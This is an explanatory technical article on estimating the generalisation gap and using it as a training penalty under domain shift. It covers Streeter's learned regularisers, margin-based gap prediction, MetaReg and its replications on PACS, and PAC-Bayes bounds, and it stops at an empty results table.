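# Generalisation-gap estimates as training penalties under domain shift

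## The generalisation gap and what domain shift adds to it

A *loss* measures how far a model's prediction is from the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or *weights*, until the average loss over a set of labelled examples, called the *training loss*, is low. The *test loss* is the average loss over examples not used in training, and it is usually higher. The *generalisation gap* is the test loss minus the training loss.

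The gap tends to widen when the new examples differ in kind from the training examples. A *domain* is a distribution of data, such as photographs from one hospital or drawings in one style. The *source* domain (there may be several) supplies the labelled training data, and the *target* domain is the one on which people finally judge the model. *Domain shift* is any difference between the two, and the gap on target data is the *shifted gap*. Several families of methods estimate this gap during training and add the estimate to the quantity that training minimises, in the hope of finding weights with a smaller gap without needing any target labels.

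Definitions of the generalisation gap differ slightly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines it as the difference in performance between seen and unseen examples. Another textbook, *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), measures the gap against the expected loss over the whole population and treats test minus training loss as a proxy. It warns that confusing the two can obscure noise in the test set, reuse of test data and distribution shift. Test minus training loss is good enough here, as long as it is clear which domain the test data came from.

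### Two parts of the shifted gap

Write $\hat L_S$ for the training loss, $L_S$ for the test loss on fresh source data and $L_T$ for the loss on the target. Then

$$L_T - \hat L_S = (L_S - \hat L_S) + (L_T - L_S).$$

The difference $L_S - \hat L_S$ is sampling error. It arises because training fits the weights to one finite sample, including quirks that another sample from the same domain would not share. The difference $L_T - L_S$ is the effect of the domain shift.

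A hypothetical chest X-ray classifier has a loss of 0.10 on its training images, 0.25 on new images from the same hospital and 0.60 on images from a second hospital. The shifted gap is 0.50, of which 0.15 is sampling error and 0.35 is shift. A perfect estimate of sampling error alone would predict a loss of 0.25 at the second hospital, less than half the actual figure. Collecting more images at the first hospital would reduce the 0.15 but might not change the 0.35.

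The shift part can be large even when the two domains look alike. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-classification benchmarks, by repeating the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance accounts for about one point either way in a test set of 10,000 images, the size of the new ImageNet set. Years of tuning against the old test sets might have explained the rest, but in that case later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. They gained more: each point of progress on the old ImageNet set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference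 in distribution, with slightly harder images in the new sets. (Their own "generalization gap" is a narrower thing, the random sampling error of the new test set.)

Some of the shift part may also be impossible to remove. If the second hospital's scanner produces blurrier images, even a model trained there would do worse. *WOODS* (2022), a set of time-series benchmarks, contains a constructed dataset where the drop is 75 points measured against performance on the training domains, but 65 points measured against a model trained on a mixture of all the domains. A better method could recover at most those 65 points.

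### The estimate as a penalty

The methods share one form of objective. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\hat L_S(\theta) + \lambda\,\hat G(\theta),$$

where $\hat G$ is the gap estimate, computed without target labels, and $\lambda$ is a weight that sets how much the estimate counts. With an exact estimate and $\lambda = 1$ the sum would simply be the target loss, which is why the exact gap is an ideal penalty, as Streeter (2019), in *Learning Optimal Linear Regularizers*, shows. Real estimates are often not even in units of loss. Some are distances between two sets of data, others variances, so $\lambda$ has to convert units as well as express trust, and somebody has to choose it without looking at the target.

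The estimate affects training only through how it changes with the weights. An estimate that added 0.35 to the loss of every possible model would forecast the gap well but be useless as a penalty, because it would leave the ranking of models unchanged. Conversely, an estimate that is far too high everywhere may still move the weights in a good direction.

Plain regularisation covers the common methods for reducing overfitting: weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step; dropout, which switches off random units during training; early stopping; and standard data augmentation, which trains on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images. None of them contains an estimate of loss on another domain. But the distinction between plain regularisation and gap estimation depends on interpretation, because several of these methods can be interpreted as gap estimates without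 changing the arithmetic. Streeter interprets dropout this way. Training with dropout is equivalent to adding a penalty equal to the training loss with dropout minus the training loss without it, and in his account the best dropout rate makes this difference the tightest estimate of the generalisation gap.

Weight decay can be read in a similar way. A theorem in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) bounds the gap of a small network, with one input variable and one hidden layer, by the size of its weights. It is doubtful how far this carries over to practice. In experiments in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023), training runs that ended with the same weight norm generalised differently, so the norm alone cannot explain generalisation. The older Bayesian justification, in which the penalty expresses a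 prior belief that weights are small, is also weaker now. Large networks mostly use a decoupled form of weight decay that shrinks the weights directly and adds no term to the loss, and according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) this breaks the Bayesian interpretation.

Sorting penalties by the data used to compute them is more useful. The norm of the weights is the same whether the next images are photographs or sketches, so on its face it can track only sampling error, though it might correlate with the shift part without being designed to. An estimate meant to capture the shift part needs some evidence about how domains differ.

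### What data the estimate can use

In the most restricted setting, the only data available is labelled data from one source domain. This data does not show how another domain would differ, so the estimate has to come from the model itself or from artificial perturbations, for instance of the weights or inputs. Using this estimate assumes that a model that tolerates those perturbations will also tolerate the real shift.

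With several labelled source domains, a method can compare them, or hold one out and measure how much the loss rises on it. This setting is called *domain generalisation* if the target is unavailable during training. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as learning from domains whose joint distributions of inputs and labels all differ, so as to minimise error on an unseen domain. The differences among the source domains then serve as a proxy for the difference between the sources and the target, but three domains give only three pairs to compare, however many images each contains.

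*Domain adaptation* adds unlabelled data from the target, such as the second hospital's X-rays without their diagnoses. These data allow an estimate to measure directly how the inputs have changed, but they give no direct evidence about the target's labels. Somebody must also know the target in advance and collect data there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) regard this as less realistic, because the discrepancies in real prediction problems are unforeseen.

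### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Unlabelled target data are not enough to determine a classifier's error on the target. In a two-class problem, two possible targets, A and B, could have exactly the same inputs and opposite labels. Any classifier is wrong on B exactly where it is right on A, so its two error rates add up to 1. If it errs on 10% of A, it errs on 90% of B. Any gap estimate computed from the source data, the weights and the unlabelled target inputs is the same for both targets, because all of these are identical. To be a valid upper bound on the error for both, it has to allow for 90%. Such a bound cannot fall below 50%, the error rate of random guessing, for any classifier.

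The argument doesn't require reversing every label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives a proof that reverses labels only in a region of inputs where the source has no data. Suppose 40% of target inputs fall in that region. The classifier's errors there add a total of 40 percentage points to its error rates on the two targets, so its error rate is at least 20% on at least one of them. More source data can't lower this bound. When a model trained on photographs must classify sketches, nearly every target input lies in such a region.

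Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) gave an exact condition for this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift single out one set of label probabilities for those inputs. Estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor. Assumptions that sound sensible may still not be enough. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects theorems in which the relation between input and label stays fixed and a single predictor does well on both domains, yet the learner's error is more likely than not to exceed one half.

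These are worst cases. Hospitals do not swap diagnoses in practice, and an estimate can work well wherever its assumption roughly holds. But nobody can check the assumption from the available data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that each domain-generalisation algorithm relies on a different, untestable kind of invariance across domains. In one recent response, described in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the learner must either output a predictor with low error or reject the target sample.

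### Kinds of shift

The usual assumptions about domain shift differ in which part of the distribution changes. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a hospital may admit older patients than before, while a given X-ray remains as likely to mean pneumonia. Under *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change but each class keeps its appearance, as when an epidemic brings in more pneumonia cases that look like earlier ones. Under the third kind of shift, the relation between input and label changes. In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or blue, colour has a correlation of 0.9 with the label in one domain and 0.1 in another, while the shape of the digit keeps a correlation of 0.75 throughout. A model that learns to rely on colour in the 0.9 domain will do badly in the other.

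The estimated error depends on which kind of shift one assumes. Suppose half the X-rays at the source hospital show a shadow, and that 80% of the shadowed images and 20% of the clear ones come from patients with pneumonia. At the target hospital, 68% of images show a shadow. If a classifier calls every patient ill, its error rate equals the share of healthy patients. Under covariate shift, that share is 0.68 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.8, or about 39%. Under label shift, 68% of images can show a shadow only if 80% of patients are ill, so the error is 20%. The same data therefore give error rates that differ by a factor of about two. Garg and colleagues use a pair of bell curves to prove that a method that is right under one of these assumptions is wrong under the other.

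Both calculations reweight source examples to resemble the target. The weights are ratios of input frequencies for covariate shift and ratios of label frequencies for label shift. The covariate version requires every kind of target input to occur in the source as well. Hospitals with similar patients may meet that condition, but photographs and sketches do not, even if a horse is labelled as a horse in both.

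Once target labels are available, they can show which kind of shift raised the loss. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the rise in loss from source to target using an intermediate distribution of inputs. Input shift accounts for the changes in loss as the inputs move from the source distribution to the intermediate one, and from there to the target. A changed relation between input and label accounts for the change in loss while the inputs stay at the intermediate distribution. Because the method needs target labels, it cannot serve as a penalty.

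### The leave-one-domain-out test and the datasets

Most evidence on these methods comes from one procedure. Researchers train on all but one of a dataset's domains, measure accuracy on the hidden domain, repeat this with each domain hidden in turn, and average the results. In the version used in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), they set aside 20% of each training domain for validation, select the saved model with the best average validation accuracy, and don't use the hidden domain to make any choices.

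The similarly named *leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* is a different procedure, which chooses settings such as $\lambda$ using only the source domains. If sketches are hidden for the final test, it trains on two of the three remaining domains, scores on the third, rotates, and keeps the settings with the best average score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare it with validation on pooled source data and with an "oracle" rule that uses the target's own labels. They do not accept the oracle rule as a valid way to benchmark.

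Five multi-domain image datasets recur in this literature. The sizes are those that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give.

| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | Four photograph collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 5 | 10,729 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs | 65 | 15,588 |
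| TerraIncognita | Wild animals in camera-trap pictures from four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real images, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

Waterbirds consists of cut-out birds on backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training set appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a model can often predict the type of bird from the background alone. Results are usually reported as *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. CIFAR-10-C applies corruptions such as noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images, so the shift is easy to control but rather narrow. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), which uses CIFAR-10-C, explicitly limits its findings to shifts of this sort.

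Pretraining sometimes exposes a network to images like those in the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which is largely photographs, so the photographs in PACS are fairly familiar to the network even when they are hidden during training. The problem grows with newer models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) measured how different the domains within the standard benchmarks are from one another and found them poorly separated. It also found that CLIP, a model pretrained on images with their captions, scored highly without any training on the task, possibly because its pretraining data contained similar pictures.

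## Learning a regulariser from measured gaps

A *regulariser* is a penalty added to the training loss. People usually choose its form by hand and then try different weights until one works. They can also learn the penalty from measurements by training a few models, recording how much each model's loss rises on new data, and looking for a penalty that reproduces those rises. The measured rises contain only sampling error if the new data come from the source domain, but they also include some effect of shift if the data come from a second domain.

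### What an error in the estimate costs

The exact gap would be an ideal penalty, but computing it requires the test data, so nobody can train on it. Streeter works out what happens when the penalty is slightly wrong. Here $\hat L(\theta)$ is the training loss of a model with weights $\theta$, $L(\theta)$ is its test loss and $R(\theta)$ is the whole penalty.

Let $f(\theta) = \hat L(\theta) + R(\theta)$ be the penalised training loss, $\hat\theta$ the model that minimises it, and $\theta^*$ the model with the lowest test loss. Streeter defines the *slack* as $\Delta(\theta) = f(\theta) - L(\theta)$, which is positive where the penalty overestimates the gap and negative where it underestimates it. The *suboptimality* $S(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\hat\theta)$ is how much worse a model looks than the one training picks, so it is never negative. Because $L = f - \Delta$, the two models' test losses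 differ by the difference in their $f$ values, which is $-S(\theta^*)$, minus the difference in their slacks:

$$L(\hat\theta) - L(\theta^*) = -S(\theta^*) - \bigl[\Delta(\hat\theta) - \Delta(\theta^*)\bigr].$$

The left side is the *excess test loss*, the additional test loss from training with an imperfect penalty. In practice $\theta^*$ is unknown, but the same equation holds with any other model in its place, and the excess test loss is the largest value the right side takes over all models. Streeter calls the right side the suboptimality-adjusted slack.

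An estimate can therefore be accurate on average and still be a bad penalty. Suppose it is exactly right for 999 models out of 1,000, but too low by 0.50 for the last one, whose test loss is 0.90. The penalised loss of that model is 0.40. If the best model has a test loss of 0.45, training picks the bad one and the excess test loss is 0.45. Training minimises $f$, and underestimating the gap lowers $f$, so training tends to select models for which the estimate most underestimates the gap. Overestimating a bad model's gap does no harm, because training would have avoided that model anyway, but overestimating the best model's gap can make a worse model look better. Streeter therefore asks for an upper bound on the gap that is tight at near-optimal models. This is slightly stronger than the formula requires, because only differences in slack matter and an error of the same size for every model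 cancels out.

### Finding the weight with a linear programme

To make the search for a penalty manageable, Streeter considers penalties of the form $R(\theta) = \lambda \cdot q(\theta)$. Here $q(\theta)$ is a list of $k$ features of the model, such as the size of its weights, and $\lambda$ is a list of $k$ numbers to be found. His algorithm, LearnLinReg, takes a set of trained models with the training loss, validation loss and features of each. (The validation loss comes from held-out data and stands in for the test loss.) It works as follows:

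1. Sort the models by validation loss and take the best one.
2. Look for $\lambda$ and a scale factor $\alpha \geq 0$ such that every model's penalised loss $f_i$ is at least $\alpha V_i$, where $V_i$ is its validation loss, and such that no model has a lower $f_i$ than the best one.
3. Among the solutions, choose the one with the least total slack, $\sum_i (f_i - \alpha V_i)$.
4. If there is no solution, move to the next-best model and try again.

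All the conditions are linear in $\lambda$ and $\alpha$, so a standard solver handles each attempt quickly. The scale factor is harmless because multiplying all the validation losses by a constant does not change their order. If some $\lambda$ exactly reproduces the rescaled validation loss of every possible model, $k+1$ trained models with linearly independent measurements are enough to find it, because they give $k+1$ equations in $k+1$ unknowns.

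An invented example with one feature, the squared norm of the weights, shows how this works and where it goes wrong under shift.

| Model | Training loss | Squared norm | Source test loss | Target loss | Penalised loss, $\lambda = 0.05$ | Penalised loss, $\lambda = 0.12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| Second | 0.20 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
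| Third | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

The first model has the lowest training loss of the three, so training without a penalty would favour it, but it also has the highest source test loss. The first two runs give the equations $0.10 + 8\lambda = 0.50\alpha$ and $0.20 + 3\lambda = 0.35\alpha$, whose solution is $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 1$. With this weight, the penalised loss also equals the test loss of the third model, which was not used in the fit. The penalised loss is lowest for the second model, which has the lowest source test loss.

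The third model is best on the target, but its penalised loss is lower than the second's only if $0.30 + 2\lambda < 0.20 + 3\lambda$, that is, if the weight is above 0.10, more than twice the calibrated weight. A penalty that forecasts the source gap perfectly is therefore too weak here and raises target loss by 0.25. With a different target, it could just as easily be too strong. No single weight would forecast the target gaps, since the three models would need weights of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.125, but any weight above 0.10 selects the right model. If the target losses were available, the linear programme would return exactly 0.10, where the second and third models tie.

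None of Streeter's three experiments involves domain shift. The first is a constructed problem in which the learner estimates the biases of 100,000 coins after seeing one flip of each. A perfect linear penalty exists for this problem, with zero slack for every model. The other two retrain the last layer of an image classifier, one for handwritten digits and one for flowers, with four penalties: the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights), the squared L2 norm, label smoothing, which mixes in some loss on uniform labels, and a linear version of dropout. In both, the L2 penalty had the lowest test loss, and the four penalties ranked in the same order by test loss as by worst suboptimality-adjusted slack.

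This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the worst adjusted slack is the same quantity as the excess test loss, apart from the scale factor and the limited set of models. On flowers, for example, the L1 penalty's best test loss was 0.024 above L2's, and its adjusted slack was 0.0236. The figures for ordinary slack are more informative. On digits, label smoothing's largest slack was about a tenth of L2's (0.18 against 1.70), but its test loss was higher. So a bound that is loose for most models can still be the better penalty if it is tight near the best ones.

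Accuracy did not follow the same order. Dropout had the highest accuracy on digits, 99.34%, but its test loss was about twice that of L2. This matters because researchers almost always report results on domain shift as accuracy, while the theory is about loss.

In a more practical test, Streeter tuned the penalty weights by alternating between solving the linear programme and training a new model with the resulting weights. With four penalties, this method came close to the best setting on its sixth run, after five random ones. Random search and Bayesian optimisation, a standard tuning method, typically needed at least ten times as many runs to do as well.

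### Predicting the gap from margins

The squared norm is a crude feature. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, found a much more predictive set, built on the *margin*, which is the distance from a training example to the boundary where the classifier would change its answer. That distance is intractable for a deep network, so they approximate it. For an example with representation $x$ at some layer, correct class $i$ and strongest rival class $j$, the margin is

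$$d(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x f_i(x) - \nabla_x f_j(x) \rVert_2},$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are now the network's scores for the two classes. The numerator is the lead of the correct class and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as $x$ moves. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten would change the margin without changing any prediction, so Jiang and colleagues divide by a measure of how spread out the representations are at that layer.

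Five numbers summarise the margins of all correctly classified training examples: the median, the two quartiles and two limits for outliers. These are computed at the input and at three hidden layers, which gives 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicts the gap between training and test accuracy.

The regression was fitted on pools of 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers) trained on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The networks differed in width, regularisation, data augmentation and other settings. On held-out networks from the same pool, the regression explained 90% of the variance in the gap for the convolutional networks, 81% for the residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 96% for those on CIFAR-100. Margins at the best layer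 alone explained 33% for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, so the hidden layers clearly carry information. In the convolutional pool, where the comparison was possible, the same regression on margins from a leading theoretical bound explained 70%.

These figures are impressive for predicting sampling error, but the regression was fitted and tested on networks produced by ordinary training, with test images from the source domain. Later, larger studies of gap measures include other conditions. Jiang and colleagues left open whether their finding could improve training, and Streeter also called this an open question. There is good reason to doubt that it could, because a network trained to have a low *predicted* gap would no longer resemble the networks in the pool. The regression might then badly underestimate its gap, which is the failure that the slack formula describes.

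Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a different kind of learned predictor during training. In *Neural Complexity Measures*, they train a second neural network to predict the main network's gap in loss, and add this prediction to the main network's training loss. The predictor's inputs are some training examples with their labels, some held-out examples without labels, and the main network's predictions on both. As the main network trains, they store snapshots of it with their measured gaps, and keep fitting the predictor to these snapshots. The weight on the penalty starts at zero and rises to one.

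The repeated fitting is a sensible way to correct underestimates. If training drifts towards models whose gap the predictor underestimates, those models enter the stored snapshots with their true gaps, and the predictor's error shrinks. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the margin regression and with a follow-up that replaced the linear model with a small neural network. They describe both as correlational. On CIFAR images, their penalty raised accuracy from 79.76% to 81.15%, while a plain network four times the size reached 80.47%. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the penalty raised accuracy from 93.23% to 93.83%, about level with the larger network.

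For a single dataset, however, they measure the gap by splitting the data at random into training and validation parts, so there is no domain shift between the two. The obvious change would be to split by domain, which a slightly earlier method had already done with a simpler penalty.

### MetaReg

Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2018), in *MetaReg*, learn a penalty from loss measured on a second source domain. They cut the network in two: a *feature network*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a *task network*, which turns those numbers into a class. The penalty applies only to the task network's weights $\theta$:

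$$R_\phi(\theta) = \sum_i \phi_i\,|\theta_i|.$$

Each weight has its own coefficient $\phi_i$. A positive one shrinks the weight towards zero and a negative one pushes it away from zero, so the penalty resembles weight decay with a separately learned strength for every weight. The coefficients come from this procedure:

1. Train one shared feature network on all source domains, and a separate task network on each domain, with no penalty.
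2. Pick two source domains at random, $a$ and $b$, and copy the task network of $a$.
3. Train the copy for a few gradient steps on data from $a$, with the current penalty included.
4. Measure the copy's loss on data from $b$, without the penalty.
5. Change $\phi$ in the direction that would have made this loss lower.
6. Repeat with new pairs, starting from task networks at various stages of their training.
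7. Fix $\phi$, and train a new task network from scratch on all source domains with the penalty.

The fifth step requires differentiating through the training steps before it. With a single step of size $\eta$, the calculation is short. Writing $L_a$ and $L_b$ for the losses on the two domains,

$$\theta_i' = \theta_i - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_i} + \phi_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L_b(\theta')}{\partial \phi_i} = -\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_i)\,\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial \theta_i}(\theta').$$

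Suppose a positive weight responds to brush strokes, which help to classify paintings ($a$) but cause errors on photographs ($b$). Increasing the weight raises $L_b$, so the second expression is negative and the update increases $\phi_i$. The penalty then shrinks that weight more strongly.

Balaji and colleagues judge $R_\phi$ by the loss of the model it produces, rather than fitting it to the gap itself. Streeter's slack analysis is ultimately about that loss too. They therefore don't need to ask whether the penalty is an upper bound, but its value can't be used as a forecast of the gap and can even be negative. It is a gap estimate only in the loose sense that measured loss on another domain determines its coefficients.

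The conditions under which the penalty is learned also differ from those in which it is used, in two ways. The feature network in step 1 trains on every source domain, including $b$, so the loss on $b$ is probably lower than it would be on an unseen domain. And the penalty is learned from a few steps of training on one domain, but is then used throughout a full training run on several.

### The reported gains and later tests

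Balaji and colleagues tested their learned regulariser on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, holding out each domain in turn. Compared with plain training, it raised average accuracy on the held-out domain from 69.28% to 72.62% with AlexNet, an early image network. The gains were smaller with stronger networks, from 79.9% to 81.7% with ResNet-18 and from 82.6% to 83.6% with ResNet-50. On Amazon product reviews, where the domains are product categories and the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2%.

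An ablation suggests that the learned coefficients matter. With ResNet-18 and art as the hidden domain, plain training scored 79.9%, an L1 penalty with equal coefficients 79.7%, and the learned L1 penalty 83.7%. A learned L2 penalty and a small neural network did almost as well. But this ablation used the domain where ResNet-18 gained most. The gain was 0.8 points on hidden sketches and 0.3 on hidden photographs.

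*Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation* (2019) replaces the penalty on weights with one on features. Li, Yang and colleagues object that MetaReg needs a coefficient for every weight it penalises, which takes a lot of computation and risks overfitting. Their critic is a small network that takes the features of a batch of images and outputs one non-negative number, which they add to the training loss. At each step they compare two updates of the feature network, one with this extra loss and one without, and adjust the critic so that the update with it gives the lower loss on held-out source domains. In their run on rotated digits, the difference between the two updates shrank to zero late in training, when the critic neither helped nor hurt. *Learning an Explicit Hyperparameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (2021) later used Feature-Critic as the baseline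 for its own learned penalties.

Li and colleagues also reimplemented MetaReg, and their results are less favourable to it. The table gives average accuracy on PACS with AlexNet.

| Experiment | Plain training | MetaReg | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | 69.28 | 72.62 | – |
| Li and colleagues, training images only | 68.7 | 69.9 | Feature-Critic, 70.4 |
| Li and colleagues, training and validation images | 69.11 | 72.62 (copied from the original) | Feature-Critic, 72.10 |

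When the developers of a competing method ran MetaReg themselves, it gained 1.2 points, about a third of the original gain. On rotated digits it did worse than plain training. They also adapted it to a harder problem, in which the hidden datasets contain new classes. There it averaged 34.0% when applied to the feature network, against 40.3% for plain training, but this result should carry little weight because the original method was not designed for this use. In all these tests, the developers had less reason to tune MetaReg well than to tune their own method.

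Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, asked how much of the gain a far simpler change could give. They set the last layer of AlexNet to random values, kept it fixed, and trained the rest of the network as usual. Average accuracy on PACS was 70.00%, against 67.74% for their own plain training. This 2.26-point gain is about two-thirds of the one Balaji and colleagues reported, although the method measures nothing about domains. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose by seven points. It rose by almost three points on cartoons and fell by one on art.

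Their comparison has its own weaknesses. They copied MetaReg's numbers instead of rerunning it, and they started the random-layer networks from the trained baseline, so these networks had more training in total. MetaReg's average is still the highest. But plain training with AlexNet scores from 67.7% to 69.3% across these experiments, a spread larger than the gain from MetaReg in Li and colleagues' run. An improvement of one or two points is hard to interpret when the baselines differ by that much.

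### How few domains the penalty is learned from

Hiding one PACS domain leaves three, which form three pairs, or six if order counts, since training on photographs and testing on cartoons differs from the reverse. In the AlexNet experiments, the penalty has a separate coefficient for each of the more than 50 million weights in the last three layers. By comparison, Jiang and colleagues fitted 20 coefficients and a constant to hundreds of networks.

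More images from the same domains add no new pairs of domains. Balaji and colleagues learned the penalty from 10% of the PACS images, continued training the model on the rest, and still reached 82.86% on the held-out art domain, against 83.71% with a penalty learned from all the images. They present this as an advantage, and it does save computing time. But the same result would also be expected if the penalty is limited by the number of domains, which they did not vary.

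The composition of the pairs matters too. When sketches are the hidden domain, the penalty comes entirely from photographs, art and cartoons, none of which are bare line drawings, so one would expect it to help least there. The evidence for this is mixed, as the gain on hidden sketches was only 0.8 points with ResNet-18 but 3.9 with AlexNet.

It is also hard to check a learned penalty before using it. The check needs a domain that had no part in learning the penalty, and the target domain can't be used. Holding out one of the three source domains leaves a single pair to learn from. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that meta-learning, which covers methods that learn part of the training procedure in this way, performs well when there are very many domains. PACS has only four. The same shortage affects MLDG, the method in *Learning to Generalize* (2017), which splits the source domains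 in a similar way but uses the split to choose the weight updates directly instead of learning a penalty.

Another option is to learn far fewer numbers. In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) return to something close to Streeter's weighted sum. They fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, on a loss with nine terms, including the L1 and L2 norms of the weights and their distances from the pretrained weights. To choose the nine coefficients, the learning rate and a few other settings, they run many short trials and score each one on a small labelled set from a different domain than the training data. This set can be as small as 1,000 examples, and the final tests use yet other domains. Choi and colleagues report improvements of 6.0% and 1.5% over the best earlier methods on a camera-trap benchmark and a satellite-image benchmark, respectively. They also report that the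 method needed at most 5% more computation than ordinary fine-tuning on most benchmarks.

A dozen settings are much harder to overfit than 50 million coefficients, but the search still assumes that one shift represents all the others. That is plausible for camera traps, where the validation set and the final test can both consist of new locations, but less plausible when the validation set contains cartoons and the target is sketches.

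## PAC-Bayes bounds and sharpness as penalties

A penalty learned from example models can underestimate the generalisation gap of the model that training selects. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoids this problem on source data. It is an upper limit on test loss that, with high probability, holds for every model at once, including the one training selects. The guarantee does not extend to data from another domain.

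### The bound and its terms

PAC-Bayes theory deals with a distribution $Q$ over weights instead of a single setting. Each prediction uses new weights drawn from $Q$, and the loss is the average over these draws. In practice $Q$ is usually a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, so each draw is the trained weights plus noise.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state the classic form of the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all distributions $Q$ simultaneously satisfy

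$$L_S(Q) \le \hat L_S(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

- $\hat L_S(Q)$ is the average training loss over draws from $Q$, and $L_S(Q)$ is the expected loss on new source data. Both use a loss that lies between 0 and 1.
- $n$ is the number of training examples.
- $P$, the *prior*, is a distribution over weights that somebody fixes without looking at those $n$ examples.
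- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. It is zero if the two are identical.
- $\delta$ is the failure probability, the chance of drawing a training set so unrepresentative that the bound is wrong.

The square root is the gap estimate. For 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 5,000 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.05, the logarithm is 9.19, so the estimate is $\sqrt{5009.19/120000}$, or about 0.20. If $Q$ were identical to $P$, it would be 0.009. Almost all of the penalty therefore comes from how far training has moved $Q$ from the prior. The failure probability has little effect, since lowering $\delta$ to one in a million raises the estimate only from 0.204 to 0.205.

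The penalty depends on the width of the noise as well as the distance. If $Q$ and $P$ are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$. A distance of 3 and a $\sigma$ of 0.03 give the 5,000 in the example. Doubling $\sigma$ to 0.06 reduces the divergence to 1,250 and the penalty to 0.10. But more noise usually raises the training loss too, so doubling it lowers the bound only if the loss rises by less than the penalty falls. The bound is therefore lowest for networks whose training loss stays low when their weights change slightly, which links it to sharpness.

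### Training on the bound

A bound on an error rate is *vacuous* if it is above 1, because no error rate can be. For networks with more weights than training examples, older bounds were far above 1. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained nonvacuous bounds by making the bound the training objective. They used 55,000 images of handwritten digits in two classes (0 to 4 and 5 to 9) and networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. They trained each network in the ordinary way, then ran gradient descent on a bound closely related to the one above, adjusting both the centre and the widths of $Q$. The prior's centre was the network's random starting point.

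The resulting bounds on the error rate ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the noisy networks' actual test error was 3.2% to 3.5%. The bound responds to overfitting. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels as a control, the KL divergence rose to 201,131 and the bound to 1.35, which is vacuous, as it should be for a network with a test error of about 50%.

After the second stage, the noisy networks had about twice the test error of the original networks, which ranged from 1.3% to 1.8%. But Dziugaite and Roy were trying to explain why ordinary networks generalise, and did not present the procedure as a better way to train them.

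Part of the looseness comes from the square-root form, which simplifies a tighter inequality that can only be solved numerically. If the training loss in the worked example is 0.03, the square-root form limits the test loss to 0.234, and the numerical solution limits it to 0.154. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues train on a different simplification, which is tighter than the square-root form when losses are below about 0.25. They then compute the final bound numerically and call it a *risk certificate*. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on MNIST, the full ten-class set of handwritten digits.

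| Training objective | Prior's centre | Certificate | Test error, noisy weights | Test error, centre of $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
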